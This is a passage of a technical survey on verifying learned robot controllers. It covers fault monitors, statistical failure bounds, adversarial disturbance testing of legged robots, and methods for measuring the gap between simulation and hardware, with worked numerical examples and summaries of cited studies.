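A fixed boundary depends on the model used to calculate it, so a monitor can also check that model. In the example plant, it can calculate dx/dt − x − u at every moment. If the model is right, the result equals d and stays between −2 and 2. At 60% strength, the missing push adds −0.4u. In still air, the result leaves that range once the command exceeds 5 in size, which happens just past x = 1.67 with the learned controller u = −3x. That is well below the new recovery limit of 4, so the monitor could still lower its switching point in time. But wind can hide the fault. At x = 1.67, a steady push of 2 towards zero would make up for the missing push, and the monitor would calculate 0, as it would with working equipment in still air.

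Fisac and colleagues built a version of this test into their framework. It estimates the unknown part of the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at each state, and uses the estimate to bound the disturbance there. The framework computes the safe region from these bounds. If new measurements fall outside the bounds or too close to them, it applies the safe action even where the computed region would not require it.

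They also prove how long the model can be trusted after a measurement. This time is the distance between the measured disturbance and the edge of its bound, divided by the product of the plant's top speed and the sum of the maximum rates at which the disturbance and the bound can change with the plant's state. If the example plant has a bound of 2 everywhere, a current disturbance of 0.5 and a top speed of 20, and the disturbance changes by at most 1 per unit of x, the model is certain to hold for another (2 − 0.5)/(20 × 1) = 0.075 seconds.

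In the experiment, a small quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path near the ground while the framework supervised it. It learned a suitable controller without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. The experimenters then switched on a fan, a disturbance the drone had not encountered before. With the online check, the drone retreated from the region where its model had stopped working. Without the check, such a disturbance can make the drone hit the ground, even under a safety controller designed for the worst case. The fan is a good test because the theory assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, and the fan changed that function during the flight.

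A monitor has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting faults. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a new trajectory fits the dynamics in past data and lets the designer choose the false-positive rate. Even a low rate can produce many alarms. With ten independent checks per second and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the monitor would interrupt a healthy machine about every 17 minutes on average.

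Accumulating evidence over several readings reduces false alarms but takes time, particularly when nobody knows what kind of change to look for. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured this delay for software that predicts the paths of vehicles. The average was 8.2 time steps when the detector had a full description of the change and 12.4 when it had none, with about the same false-alarm rate. If each step lasted 0.1 seconds and no controller acted in the meantime, an error in the example plant would grow 2.3-fold during the shorter delay and 3.5-fold during the longer one. The extra delay for an unknown fault may therefore make it impossible to recover an unstable plant.

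A fault detector may also mistake harmless new conditions for faults. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) states that its fault detector for robots may give false positives when a mobile robot moves onto different terrain, because the detector assumes fixed operating conditions.

### Faults that leave the data looking normal

Many detectors look for unusual values. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, argue that these detectors miss an important class of faults, in which each measured quantity keeps its usual range and frequency and only the relation between the quantities changes.

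In the example plant, a weakened actuator can go undetected while the state is at rest. With u = −3x and a steady push of 1, the healthy plant rests at x = 0.5 with a command of −1.5. With the actuator at 60% strength, a push of 0.4 produces the same two readings. The test value dx/dt − x − u is also 1 in both cases, within the limit of 2. The fault becomes visible only when the state moves. After the push stops, the error halves every 0.35 seconds in the healthy plant and every 0.87 seconds in the faulty one. A monitor that estimates the actuator's strength from this motion would find 60%, even though no single reading was unusual.

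Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks with ordinary anomalies in both the training and test data, but these hidden faults only in the test data. They report that existing detectors degrade sharply on these benchmarks, and that two evaluation practices had concealed the weakness. One is *point adjustment*, which counts every reading in a long fault as detected if the detector flagged just one. The other is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data and its labels. With both practices, even a method without any training matched or beat the established ones. An alarm near the end of a fault may be useless to a controller in flight, so a score that treats it as a complete success is misleading.

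The SPIE-AD method fits a short equation of motion to each stretch of data and compares its coefficients with those from normal operation. It sets the normal range using only fault-free data, by measuring how much the coefficients vary from one part of those data to another. Its developers report that it did better than the alternatives on all eight benchmarks.

Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives the following F1 scores without point adjustment. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty readings found, and a perfect score is 100.

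| Benchmark | Source of data | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck | simulated aircraft | 92.0 | 80.3 (Anomaly Transformer) |
| UAVSimG | simulated drone | 94.2 | 64.3 (GANF) |
| UAVEMA | simulated drone | 96.5 | 36.0 (GAT) |
| AIDCartridge | simulated insulin delivery | 91.5 | 13.8 (OFA) |
| Medtronic | real insulin delivery, blocked tube | 70.0 | 57.9 (OFA) |
| Epilepsy | real brain recordings, seizures | 69.0 | 33.1 (isolation forest) |

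The remaining two benchmarks are also simulated. The other methods are mostly neural networks that learn what normal data look like. According to the summary, nearly all of their scores fell to almost zero when they had no labelled faults for setting their thresholds. SPIE-AD did much worse on real data than on simulated data. An F1 of 70 with equal precision and recall means that three in ten alarms are false and three in ten faulty readings go unnoticed. The designers also have to tune SPIE-AD separately for each application. A blocked tube is a known fault that the experimenters kept out of the training data, so the tests again don't cover faults that nobody had thought of.

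An earlier paper by the same group, *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023), simulated a blocked insulin cartridge, a fault that had occurred in a commercial automated insulin system. The pump's log shows a normal delivery, and blood sugar breaks no safety rule at first. But a patient who sees high blood sugar may take an extra dose, and the delayed insulin then arrives on top of it and can cause a dangerous low. The method re-estimated the coefficients of a standard model of glucose and insulin and flagged all nine simulated fault cases, with deviations between 0.27 and 0.53 against an upper limit of 0.038. The limits came from only twelve fault-free runs, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The method also needs the form of the equations in advance, and a fault that added a new term, such as an extra lag, might not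 show up properly in the old coefficients.

Such an alarm shows that the model is wrong, but the backup needs a corrected model, or at least a new boundary. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) update both during operation. Their *shield* reads each command and may change it, with a penalty for each change. It keeps estimating the probability of each outcome of an action from observations, and at regular intervals a program computes a new shield from these estimates. They demonstrated it on simulated traffic lights, where an accident on a motorway sends unusual traffic through a city. Cars can queue until the next update, but in the example plant an update can come too late. If an estimate of 60% strength arrives when x is 2, the monitor can move its switching point from 6 to 3 and keep the plant safe. If the estimate arrives when x is 5, the backup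 cannot keep the plant safe against a steady push of 2.

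## Testing in simulation: random trials and deliberate search for failures

Littlewood and Rushby's formula needs a figure for how often the learned controller takes the plant to the boundary where the backup has to act. Simulation is the cheapest way to get one, because a computer can run thousands of missions overnight and simulated crashes damage nothing. Testers can draw the conditions of each run at random to estimate how often the controller fails, or they can search for conditions that make it fail. Both methods test only the simulated machine, so the simulator's own error has to be assessed separately.

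### What a run of successes supports

Suppose that a controller fails with probability e on a random run. It gets through one run with probability 1 − e, and through N independent runs with probability (1 − e)^N. If N runs all succeed, then either the failure probability is below e or the testers have seen something that had a chance of at most (1 − e)^N. They can therefore claim a failure probability below e with confidence

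1 − (1 − e)^N

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below e, (1 − e)^N must be 5% or less, where N is the number of runs, all of them successful. If e is 1%, this takes at least 299 runs. N successes support a failure rate below about 3/N.

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | below 14% |
| 100 | below 3% |
| 299 | below 1% |
| 1,000 | below 0.3% |
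| 300,000 | below 0.001% |

The runs have to be independent, and the controller has to stay the same throughout. If a run fails and the engineers retrain the controller, they have to start counting again with new runs.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of conditions that the runs came from. If no condition is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most c times that in the tests. With c = 5, 1,000 successes therefore support a failure rate in use below 1.5%. If the tests excluded a condition that can occur in use, no finite c exists, and the 1,000 successes place no limit on the failures that condition causes.

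### Two studies from 2026

Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, used this kind of bound for a 27-gram quadcopter that must reach a goal in wind without hitting obstacles. A learned planner picks a new velocity twice a second, based on an estimate of the wind, and a conventional controller carries it out. They state that the method gives no closed-loop safety guarantee in advance. Instead, they ran 2,500 simulated flights in each of four conditions and calculated a lower limit on the success rate. Their formula also allows for failures and reduces to the zero-failure bound when every run succeeds.

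| Map and wind force, as a share of the drone's weight | Successful flights | Lower limit at 95% confidence | The same limit over five trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wind zones, 0.1 to 0.5 | 59.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% to 60.9% |
| Four wind zones, 0.2 to 0.4 | 81.1% | 79.8% | 77.5% to 81.3% |
| Corridor with two zones, 0.1 to 0.5 | 65.6% | 64.0% | 57.4% to 64.0% |
| Corridor with two zones, 0.2 to 0.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 78.5% to 99.8% |

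In the corridor, the same network has a limit of 99.8% or 64.0%, depending on which winds the testers use. (The 100.0% is rounded. One flight probably failed, because with no failures in 2,500 flights the limit would be 99.9%.) Repeating the training with different random numbers gave networks with limits as low as 78.5% (last column), so a limit applies to one trained network and not to the training method.

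The disturbances in the title are "unknown" in that the planner is not told what the wind is. The test winds came from the same range as the training winds, or from a narrower band inside it. Choi and colleagues also flew a real drone between blowers, whose force was roughly 0.2 to 0.6 of the drone's weight, slightly beyond the training range. The drone succeeded in 16 of 20 flights with the two wind zones blowing in opposite directions and in 13 of 20 with both blowing the same way. A version without the wind estimate succeeded in 11 and 5. With only 20 flights per condition, these success rates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for 16 successes is 56% to 94%.

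The 100 runs with an added disturbance in *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* support a much weaker conclusion, although the study's controller has a Lyapunov proof. The plant is a laboratory device with two rotors that tilts up and down. The study plots the average response over the 100 runs but does not report the number of failures, the spread, or the ranges of the disturbance's amplitude and frequency. An average can hide a bad run. For example, 99 errors of 1° and one of 60° average about 1.6°. If the plotted errors keep their signs, errors that oscillate at different frequencies also partly cancel. Without the number of failures and the disturbance ranges, readers cannot apply the zero-failure bound.

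Only the simulations support the small tilt errors in the plots, because the proof allows much larger ones. It assumes that the disturbance is bounded and shows that the tilt error ends within ε/λ² of zero, where λ is 3 and ε is the largest mistake in the learned correction. The only limit on the correction is a cap of 10, so ε could be 10 even without a disturbance. The error could then reach 10/9 of a radian, or about 64°, on a device whose target swings 45° either way. The assumption that the disturbance is bounded is also doubtful here, as it was for a weakened actuator, because the simulated rotors deliver only 61% of the acceleration given by the controller's equations.

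### Domain randomisation

Training on a wide range of conditions should make failures rarer. The usual method is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new parameter values at the start of every run and training raises the average score over all the draws.

In the example plant, if half the training runs use a healthy actuator and half use one at 50% strength, the average penalty x² + u² is lowest at a gain of k = 3.9, compared with 2.41 for the healthy plant alone. The new gain keeps the plant stable down to 26% strength, whereas a gain of 2.41 fails below 41%. Randomisation therefore gives some protection outside the range used in training. It also raises the penalty on a healthy plant from 2.41 to 2.79, and a wider range would raise it further.

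Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, measured how such protection weakens outside the training range. In their hardest task, a simulated drone carried a load on a cable. The load weighed at most 0.25 kg in training and 0.5 kg in the test. The cable was at most 0.5 m long in training and 1 m in the test, and the random forces and torques covered twice the range in the test.

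| Training method | Error within the training range | Error outside it | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Second network that disturbs the drone | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Focus on the worst runs | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The method gives more weight to the simulated drones on which the policy currently does worst. A drone with expected score h gets a weight proportional to e^(−βh), and the designer limits how far the weights may move from the original distribution. With β = 1 and two drones scoring 10 and 8, the one scoring 8 gets 88% of the weight. The method also biases the predicted outcome of each step towards bad results.

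The errors in the table leave out flights that crashed, which makes methods that crash often look better. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 flights, but neither 12% nor 16% of 20 is a whole number. Even zero crashes in 20 flights would support only a crash rate below 14%. The test varied only quantities that training had already varied, so the results cover larger values of those quantities and not new kinds of disturbance.

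### Theorems about new environments

The zero-failure bound needs fresh runs, because training fits the controller to the runs it has already had. *Generalisation theorems* correct for this, so that the training runs can also be used to bound the failure rate. In the simplest case, a designer draws up a list of 1,000 gains, tries them all on the same 1,000 random runs, and keeps one that never failed. A bad gain, one that fails on a share e of runs, survives with probability at most (1 − e)^1000. The chance that any bad gain on the list survives is at most 1,000 times that bound. Setting this product to 5% gives e of about 1%. The training runs therefore support a failure rate below about 1%, compared with 0.3% for the same number of fresh runs.

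A neural network has too many possible settings for such a list. *PAC-Bayes* theorems, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", use a distance in place of the count. Before training, the designer fixes a probability distribution over controllers. Training produces a second distribution, and the machine draws its controller from that one. If no controller in the second distribution fails in any of the N training environments, then with 95% confidence their average failure rate in new environments is below about

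(K + ln(40√N)) / N

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. With N = 1,000 and K = 5, the limit is 1.2%. If a network had in effect memorised its training runs, K would be very large and the limit would be useless.

*Conformal* methods calculate a limit on |x| from test runs. The tester runs the controller N times and records the largest |x| in each run. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest |x| is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 values, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(N + 1). After 99 runs, the largest recorded |x| is therefore a limit that the next run exceeds with probability at most 1%. That 1% is an average over many sets of 99 runs, and an unlucky set can give a limit that later runs exceed more often.

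All these results assume that the new environment is drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, as the test winds for the BRACE drone were. If the example plant's actuator always worked in training but drops to 30% strength in use, N, K and the ranking stay the same, but the limits no longer apply.

### An adversary that learns to make a robot fall

Random trials can miss a weakness that is easy to trigger on purpose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, a robotics group at ETH Zurich (not the team that certified the planar drone), demonstrate this most clearly in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024). They first simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking forward over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second under a simple walking policy. They pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, using four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every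 two seconds, full-force pushes in random directions that also changed every two seconds, and a single impact of 0.2 seconds. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials.

They then trained a second neural network, the *adversary*, to choose the pushes within the same force limit. The adversary received the same observations as the walking policy. It lost points for every moment the robot had not failed, and gained points for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. The adversary made the robot fall every time.

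The zero-failure bound still holds. A thousand trials without a fall support a fall rate below 0.3% for pushes drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and that distribution would almost never produce the adversary's sequences. Part of the difference arises because the adversary can change the push at every step of the policy. But in a later comparison, Shi and colleagues limited an adversary to five changes a second and gave it no information about the joints, and it still made the robot fall after 1.38 seconds on average.

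Timing matters in the example plant too, because with k = 12 and the two actuator lags, the plant amplifies swings with a period of about 0.8 seconds. Suppose the actuator has no limit. A steady push of size D then moves x by at most 0.2D. Random pushes between −D and D, redrawn five times a second, typically leave x about D/6 from zero, and x would almost certainly stay within D of zero throughout a thousand one-minute runs. A push of size D that reverses every 0.4 seconds, in step with the swing, takes x to a distance of D from zero in about three seconds and eventually to 1.27D.

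Shi and colleagues used domain randomisation to train another walking policy for the robot, applying random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without the pushes, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall.

### The same attack on a competition robot

The second target was a much tougher policy, which a team had used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. It rarely fails in the field. Shi and colleagues let the adversary change the operator's velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3°, and push the feet with up to 15 newtons. They chose 3° because the real estimator's measured error came close to that on flat indoor ground. They also limited how fast each signal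 could change and penalised abrupt outputs, because an unrestricted adversary jumps between its extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

The adversary could not make the robot fall through any single channel, but it could through any two. For a test on the real robot, the experimenters used only the commands and the orientation error, because they could not reproduce the foot forces accurately. The robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, where they stopped each run before it hit the ground. When they scaled the orientation error down to at most 2°, it stayed up in both. This agreement is good evidence that the real robot has this weakness, at least on flat ground. In simulation, the adversary also caused a worse failure by steering the robot to the edge of a flight of stairs and then tipping it over.

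Shi and colleagues next retrained the policy in simulation, with the adversary acting in 5% of the runs and ordinary random disturbances in the rest. New adversaries failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and in real-world tests where an operator also pushed it. Walking performance barely changed. On a wet whiteboard and a mattress, the robot kept its balance with the retrained policy but quickly lost it with the original.

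People were poor at finding the weakness. Only three of a hundred volunteers with a background in robotics made the simple walking policy fall in simulation, in five minutes each, using joysticks to control the pushes and commands. Their quickest falls took 4.0 seconds on average, nearly three times as long as the adversary needed. Five minutes is not much practice, so the result is weak evidence of how an expert would do with a week.

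The method can find well-timed disturbances that make conventional controllers fail, as well as neural networks. In simulation, an adversary toppled a smaller robot running *model predictive control*, which plans each movement from equations.

Later work has mostly tried to make the search more efficient or more varied. *Keep on Going* (2025) argues that disturbing a humanoid robot constantly is inefficient because the robot is hard to upset at some moments, and trains an adversary to concentrate on the moments when it is vulnerable. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a learned mask to an adversary that attacks a simulated ANYmal. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) builds a collection of terrains that make a controller fail in different ways, because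 one efficient attack does not reveal the other ways to fail.

### Searches that keep track of probability

An adversary shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. The search chooses the simulator's random disturbances, with a larger penalty for less probable ones and a heavy extra penalty if the run ends safely. If gusts follow a bell curve, the penalty for each is half the square of its size in standard deviations. A single gust of 4 has a penalty of 8, while four gusts of 1.5 have a total penalty of 4.5. If either would cause a crash, the search selects the four moderate gusts, which are about 33 times as likely. Shi and colleagues cite its use to search for pedestrian movements that could make an autonomous car crash.

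*Importance sampling* estimates the failure rate itself. Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens in about one run in 32,000. Random trials would need about 3.2 million runs to measure this rate to within roughly 10%. The tester can instead draw the gusts from a bell curve centred on 4, so that half the runs crash, and count a crash in a gust of size z as e^(8−4z) of a crash. This fraction is the gust's likelihood under the real distribution divided by its likelihood under the shifted one. About 450 runs then give the same accuracy.

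Shifting the curve saves runs only if the tester knows where the failures are. If gusts below −3 also cause a crash, the true rate is about one in 720. The shifted curve would practically never produce such a gust, so the tester would still estimate one in 32,000 and calculate a small error. Another method, *splitting*, depends less on knowing where the failures are. It copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues each copy with fresh random disturbances. If one run in ten reaches the first of five increasingly dangerous levels, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on up to failure at the fifth, the failure rate is one in 100,000, and a few thousand runs can estimate it. But a failure that gives no warning, such as a sudden jam, has no intermediate levels at which to copy runs.

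### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate, as a thousand successful random trials can, because it does not draw its trials from any distribution of real conditions. It is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found a weakness if there were one, and some of Shi and colleagues' searches missed one. When they gave the adversary the exact opposite of the walking policy's reward, the traditional choice, it never made the robot fall. It learned to make the robot walk badly instead, because that lowered the reward further than a fall did. A tester who had tried only this version would have concluded that the robot was safe from pushes. Similarly, a tester who had attacked the competition policy through only one channel at a time would have concluded that it was safe.

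Testers can check a search by giving it a controller with a known weakness. Shi and colleagues did this with a walking policy trained only on pushes within 45° of straight ahead or straight behind, which left it weak against pushes from the side. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing from the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary showed that it was still vulnerable from the right. Each search had settled on a single weakness, so finding no failures is weak evidence unless testers have run several searches with different objectives and random starts.

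The retrained competition robot passed such a search within the stated ranges for commands, orientation error and foot forces. The search did not alter the robot's 208 terrain measurements, and Shi and colleagues state that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. A verifier could determine by proof whether any weaknesses remain for a plant with a handful of state variables, but a walking robot with twelve joints is far more complex than the systems in the Lyapunov results.

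### Passing a kind of disturbance that training left out

All of these searches stay within the space that the testers define. To test a controller on disturbances outside it, experimenters leave a whole kind of disturbance out of training. Sohège (2021), in *Autonomous system control in unknown operating conditions*, did this with a simulated quadcopter. A neural network controls how the drone mixes two hand-tuned controllers. The network trained on brief losses of rotor speed and on noise in the orientation sensor, and the tests added wind gusts and noise in the position sensor. The table gives the tracking error summed over a one-minute flight, averaged over ten runs.

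| Disturbance | In training? | Learned mixing | Best of four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor faults and orientation noise | yes | 50.88 m | 55.71 m |
| More frequent rotor faults | yes | 50.60 m | 57.98 m |
| Stronger orientation noise | yes | 55.17 m | 56.21 m |
| Wind gusts of up to 10 m/s | no | 52.07 m | 51.67 m |
| Position noise | no | 57.91 m | 57.15 m |
| All four kinds together | in part | 55.85 m | 55.66 m |

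The learned controller beat every alternative on the kinds of fault it had trained on, but it did not come first in any test that included a new kind. It did not fail in those tests, and it never trailed by more than about 1.3%. However, Sohège left out faults severe enough to be catastrophic, so the tests measure accuracy, not loss of control. The learned controller comes first in the overall average, which hides the difference between trained and untrained kinds.

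Passing tests on a held-out kind of fault is better evidence about unforeseen faults than passing more runs of a familiar kind, and the zero-failure bound shows roughly how much better. The sample size is now the number of kinds, however many runs the testers make of each. If they could draw kinds at random from all those the machine will ever meet, and the controller passed every one, two kinds would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 78% of kinds. Ten kinds would lower that bound to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

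Even these weak figures are too optimistic, because testers can pick only kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. Someone listing faults for the X-15 would surely have included a weak control surface, but probably not the wingtip probe that upset the electrical system. Drawing test faults at random from the accident and maintenance records of similar machines would catch some combinations like this, since the records include faults that engineers did not expect. It would still miss any fault that is new to that type of machine.

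## Measuring the difference between simulator and machine

A simulated run shows only how the controller behaves in the simulator, however testers choose the faults. To find out how much of the result carries over to the real machine, engineers can start the machine and the simulator from the same state, give both the same command, and compare where they end up. The difference is called the *simulation gap*.

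Suppose the real machine is the example plant with its two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds and a largest push of 2, and the simulator omits the lags. From rest at zero, a command of 2 held for 0.1 seconds moves the simulated x to 0.2. The real x reaches only about 0.02, a gap of about 0.18, because the push has hardly begun to build up. This comparison exposes the lags even if nobody suspected them, which proofs and simulations based on the incomplete equation could not do.

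### From a measured gap to a verified controller

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used such comparisons in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* to verify controllers for small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech's Robotarium and for a four-legged robot. They simulated both with a *unicycle model*, which describes a point that drives forwards or backwards and turns. The model left out the quadruped's leg movements and the separate walking controller that produced them from speed and turning commands 1,000 times a second. The method has four steps.

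1. Send the real robot to a random place, give it a random command, and record its position and heading after one time step of the model (0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots, 0.1 seconds for the quadruped). Keep the command going for a second or more, so that the next sample is nearly independent of this one.
2. Calculate how far the model's prediction was from the recorded result, and keep the largest error over all the samples. Call it Λ.
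3. Add this error to the simulator. At every step, the program adds a random disturbance of size up to Λ to the model's prediction.
4. Run the controller through randomly generated scenarios in this noisier simulator, and count the failures.

The zero-failure bound applies to the second step, where a "failure" is an error above Λ. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a Λ of 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of steps at 95% confidence. For the quadruped, 100 samples supported only 97%. Akella and colleagues recorded 2,400 steps of the wheeled robots in all and confirmed that 0.198 was above the 99.5% cutoff in this larger set. This allowance, which combines errors in position and heading, is generous because a wheeled robot can drive at most 7 millimetres and turn at most 0.1 radians in one step.

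Each robot had to reach a goal within 200 steps without a collision. The wheeled robot had to avoid ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the quadruped had to avoid five fixed obstacles. For each machine, the researchers went through at least ten sets of controllers before they found one that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, at 95% confidence. Trying ten candidates weakens that confidence, but the result held when the researchers then ran 20,000 scenarios with each chosen controller, which largely removes this concern in simulation. On hardware, without any further tuning, the wheeled robots completed all 40 randomised runs and the quadruped completed all 10.

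### From one step to a whole run

The guarantee for Λ covers single steps, but the task takes up to 200. If each step has a 0.5% chance of an error above Λ, the usual bound on the chance of at least one such error is the sum of these chances, called the *union bound*. Over 200 steps it comes to 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the steps were independent, a run would have a 37% chance of staying within Λ throughout. For the quadruped, with a 3% chance per step, the union bound passes 100% at 34 steps. An error above Λ need not cause a collision, so the real success rate may be far higher, but the theorem doesn't give a figure for it.

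More samples would help, but a 99% guarantee over 200 steps requires a failure rate of 0.005% per step, and showing that takes about 60,000 samples. The testers could instead treat each run as one sample and record its largest error, in which case about 300 runs would support a 99% guarantee. But with 300 real runs of the finished controller, they could count the collisions directly.

The third step of the method also treats the error as random noise, drawn independently at each time step. In time steps of 0.1, the example plant with k = 5 moves from x to 0.6x plus the error. If the simulator draws the error uniformly between −Λ and Λ, x is typically about 0.7Λ from zero. If the real error is always Λ, as it might be on a sloping floor, x settles at 2.5Λ. Both kinds of error give the same Λ in the one-step measurements. The theorem places the real next state within the range of simulated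 ones, but the real errors need not follow the simulated distribution. Verifying the controller against the worst sequence of errors of size up to Λ, by proof or with a trained adversary, would close this part of the gap.

The measured gap also depends on the starting states. The example plant's gap of 0.18 is for an actuator that starts at rest. If the actuator is pushing with −2 when the command changes to 2, the real x moves about 0.17 in the wrong direction during the next 0.1 seconds, and the gap is about 0.37. Measurements that always began at rest would miss this larger gap, and a controller that often reverses its command would regularly produce gaps above the measured Λ. Akella and colleagues drove the robot to a random point and then sampled random commands, whereas a controller steering around obstacles produces its own mixture of states and commands. They expect much of the future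 work on the method to go into choosing how to sample.

There were too few hardware runs to make up for these weaknesses. Forty successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7%, and ten successes only that it is below about 26%. The runs are good evidence that the unicycle model was adequate for this task in these laboratories, but weak evidence for the 99% that the controllers reached in simulation.

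All the samples came from calm laboratory conditions, and the measured gap depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) showed this with another quadruped, a Unitree A1, in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They searched for the test conditions in which the simulated robot scored worst, and for those in which the real and simulated scores differed most. Subtracting the largest difference from the worst simulated score gives, with a stated probability, a lower limit on the real robot's average score in the worst test. They divided disturbances into known ones, which the testers can set, and unknown ones, which they can't. The gap they measured differed between environments. A Λ measured on a laboratory floor is therefore little guide to the gap on gravel, and testers have to measure it again there.

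### Gaps that depend on the state and the command

A single limit Λ on the gap has to cover the worst case, so it is larger than necessary elsewhere. In the example plant, the gap when starting from rest is about 0.09 times the size of the command, so it is small for gentle commands. A *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u) gives a separate limit for each state x and command u, and the designer can build a controller that tolerates any gap within these limits.

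Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculated such functions for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, and for a pendulum. They compared simple equations with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. For each pairing of a state from a dense set with a command from a finite list, they ran the simulator 1,000 times and averaged the results. They then fitted a formula that lies above every difference between these averages and the equations' predictions. The final function adds allowances for the states between the samples and for the limited number of runs.

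An earlier TurtleBot controller, designed with a gap function that ignored the simulator's randomness, collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a collision rate below 0.3% in that simulator and from that start. The theorem covers only the average path, with a probability of about 96%. The average path can be safe even when some runs are not, for example if most runs clear an obstacle and a few hit it. The fitted function hardly varied and allowed an error of about 11 centimetres per step in each direction. The robot can drive at most 1 centimetre in a step, so the bound is very loose.

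The work guarantees nothing on hardware, because it measures the difference between equations and a simulator. Any conclusion about a real robot assumes that the simulator is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurement on real machines to future work, as does *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), which represents the gap function by a neural network. Moving to hardware is a large step. With 441 combinations of commands and 1,000 repeats of each, a single starting state takes 441,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. That is 73.5 minutes of motion, not counting the time needed to return the robot to its start after every step.

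Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, relied on a wide margin for error instead of measuring the difference between simulator and machine. They trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, and tested each network on random simulated starts and disturbances. They added any scenario that caused a failure to the next round of training. When a network passed, they enlarged the region of starting states and repeated the process. The final regions were 6 times as large for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor as those that a mathematical method certified. On real hardware under strong disturbances, the networks did better than established controllers, and networks from the last round transferred better than those from the first. Curcio and colleagues propose using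 the size of the region, before deployment, as an indication of how well a controller will transfer. This is plausible, because a controller that can recover from a wider range of states has more room for model error. But the statistical guarantee covers only simulated scenarios, and the size of the region does not measure how much the simulator differs from the real machine.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

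Often the operator needs only one number, such as the share of missions that succeed. It can come from many simulated trials and a few *paired* trials, each of which the testers run once on the machine and once in a simulator set up to match:

estimated success rate = simulated success rate over all trials + (real − simulated success rate over the paired trials)

Suppose the simulator succeeds in 84% of 10,000 trials. In 100 paired trials, the machine succeeds 78 times and the simulator 82 times. The correction is therefore −4 points, and the estimated success rate of the machine is 80%. The correction removes the bias of a simulator that is always too optimistic. The estimate's precision depends on how often the machine and the simulator succeed and fail in the same trials.

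Suppose a machine and its simulator each succeed in 80% of trials and give the same result in 95% of paired trials. A single real result, counted as 1 for success or 0 for failure, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between a real result and its simulated partner averages zero and is 1 or −1 in 5% of pairs, so its variance is 0.05. If simulated trials are plentiful, only the variance of the difference matters, and the same precision would take 0.16/0.05 = 3.2 times as many real trials without the simulator. With 100 real trials, pairing narrows the 95% interval around 80% from about ±8 points to about ±4.4.

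If the agreement drops to 84%, the variance of the difference is 0.16 and the simulator brings no gain. If the two results are unrelated, they still agree in 68% of trials by chance, and the variance is 0.32, so the simulator makes the estimate worse. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying the simulated results by a factor chosen to suit their correlation with the real ones. With n pairs, k further simulated trials and a correlation of ρ, the variance is that of n real trials multiplied by

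1 − ρ² k/(k + n)

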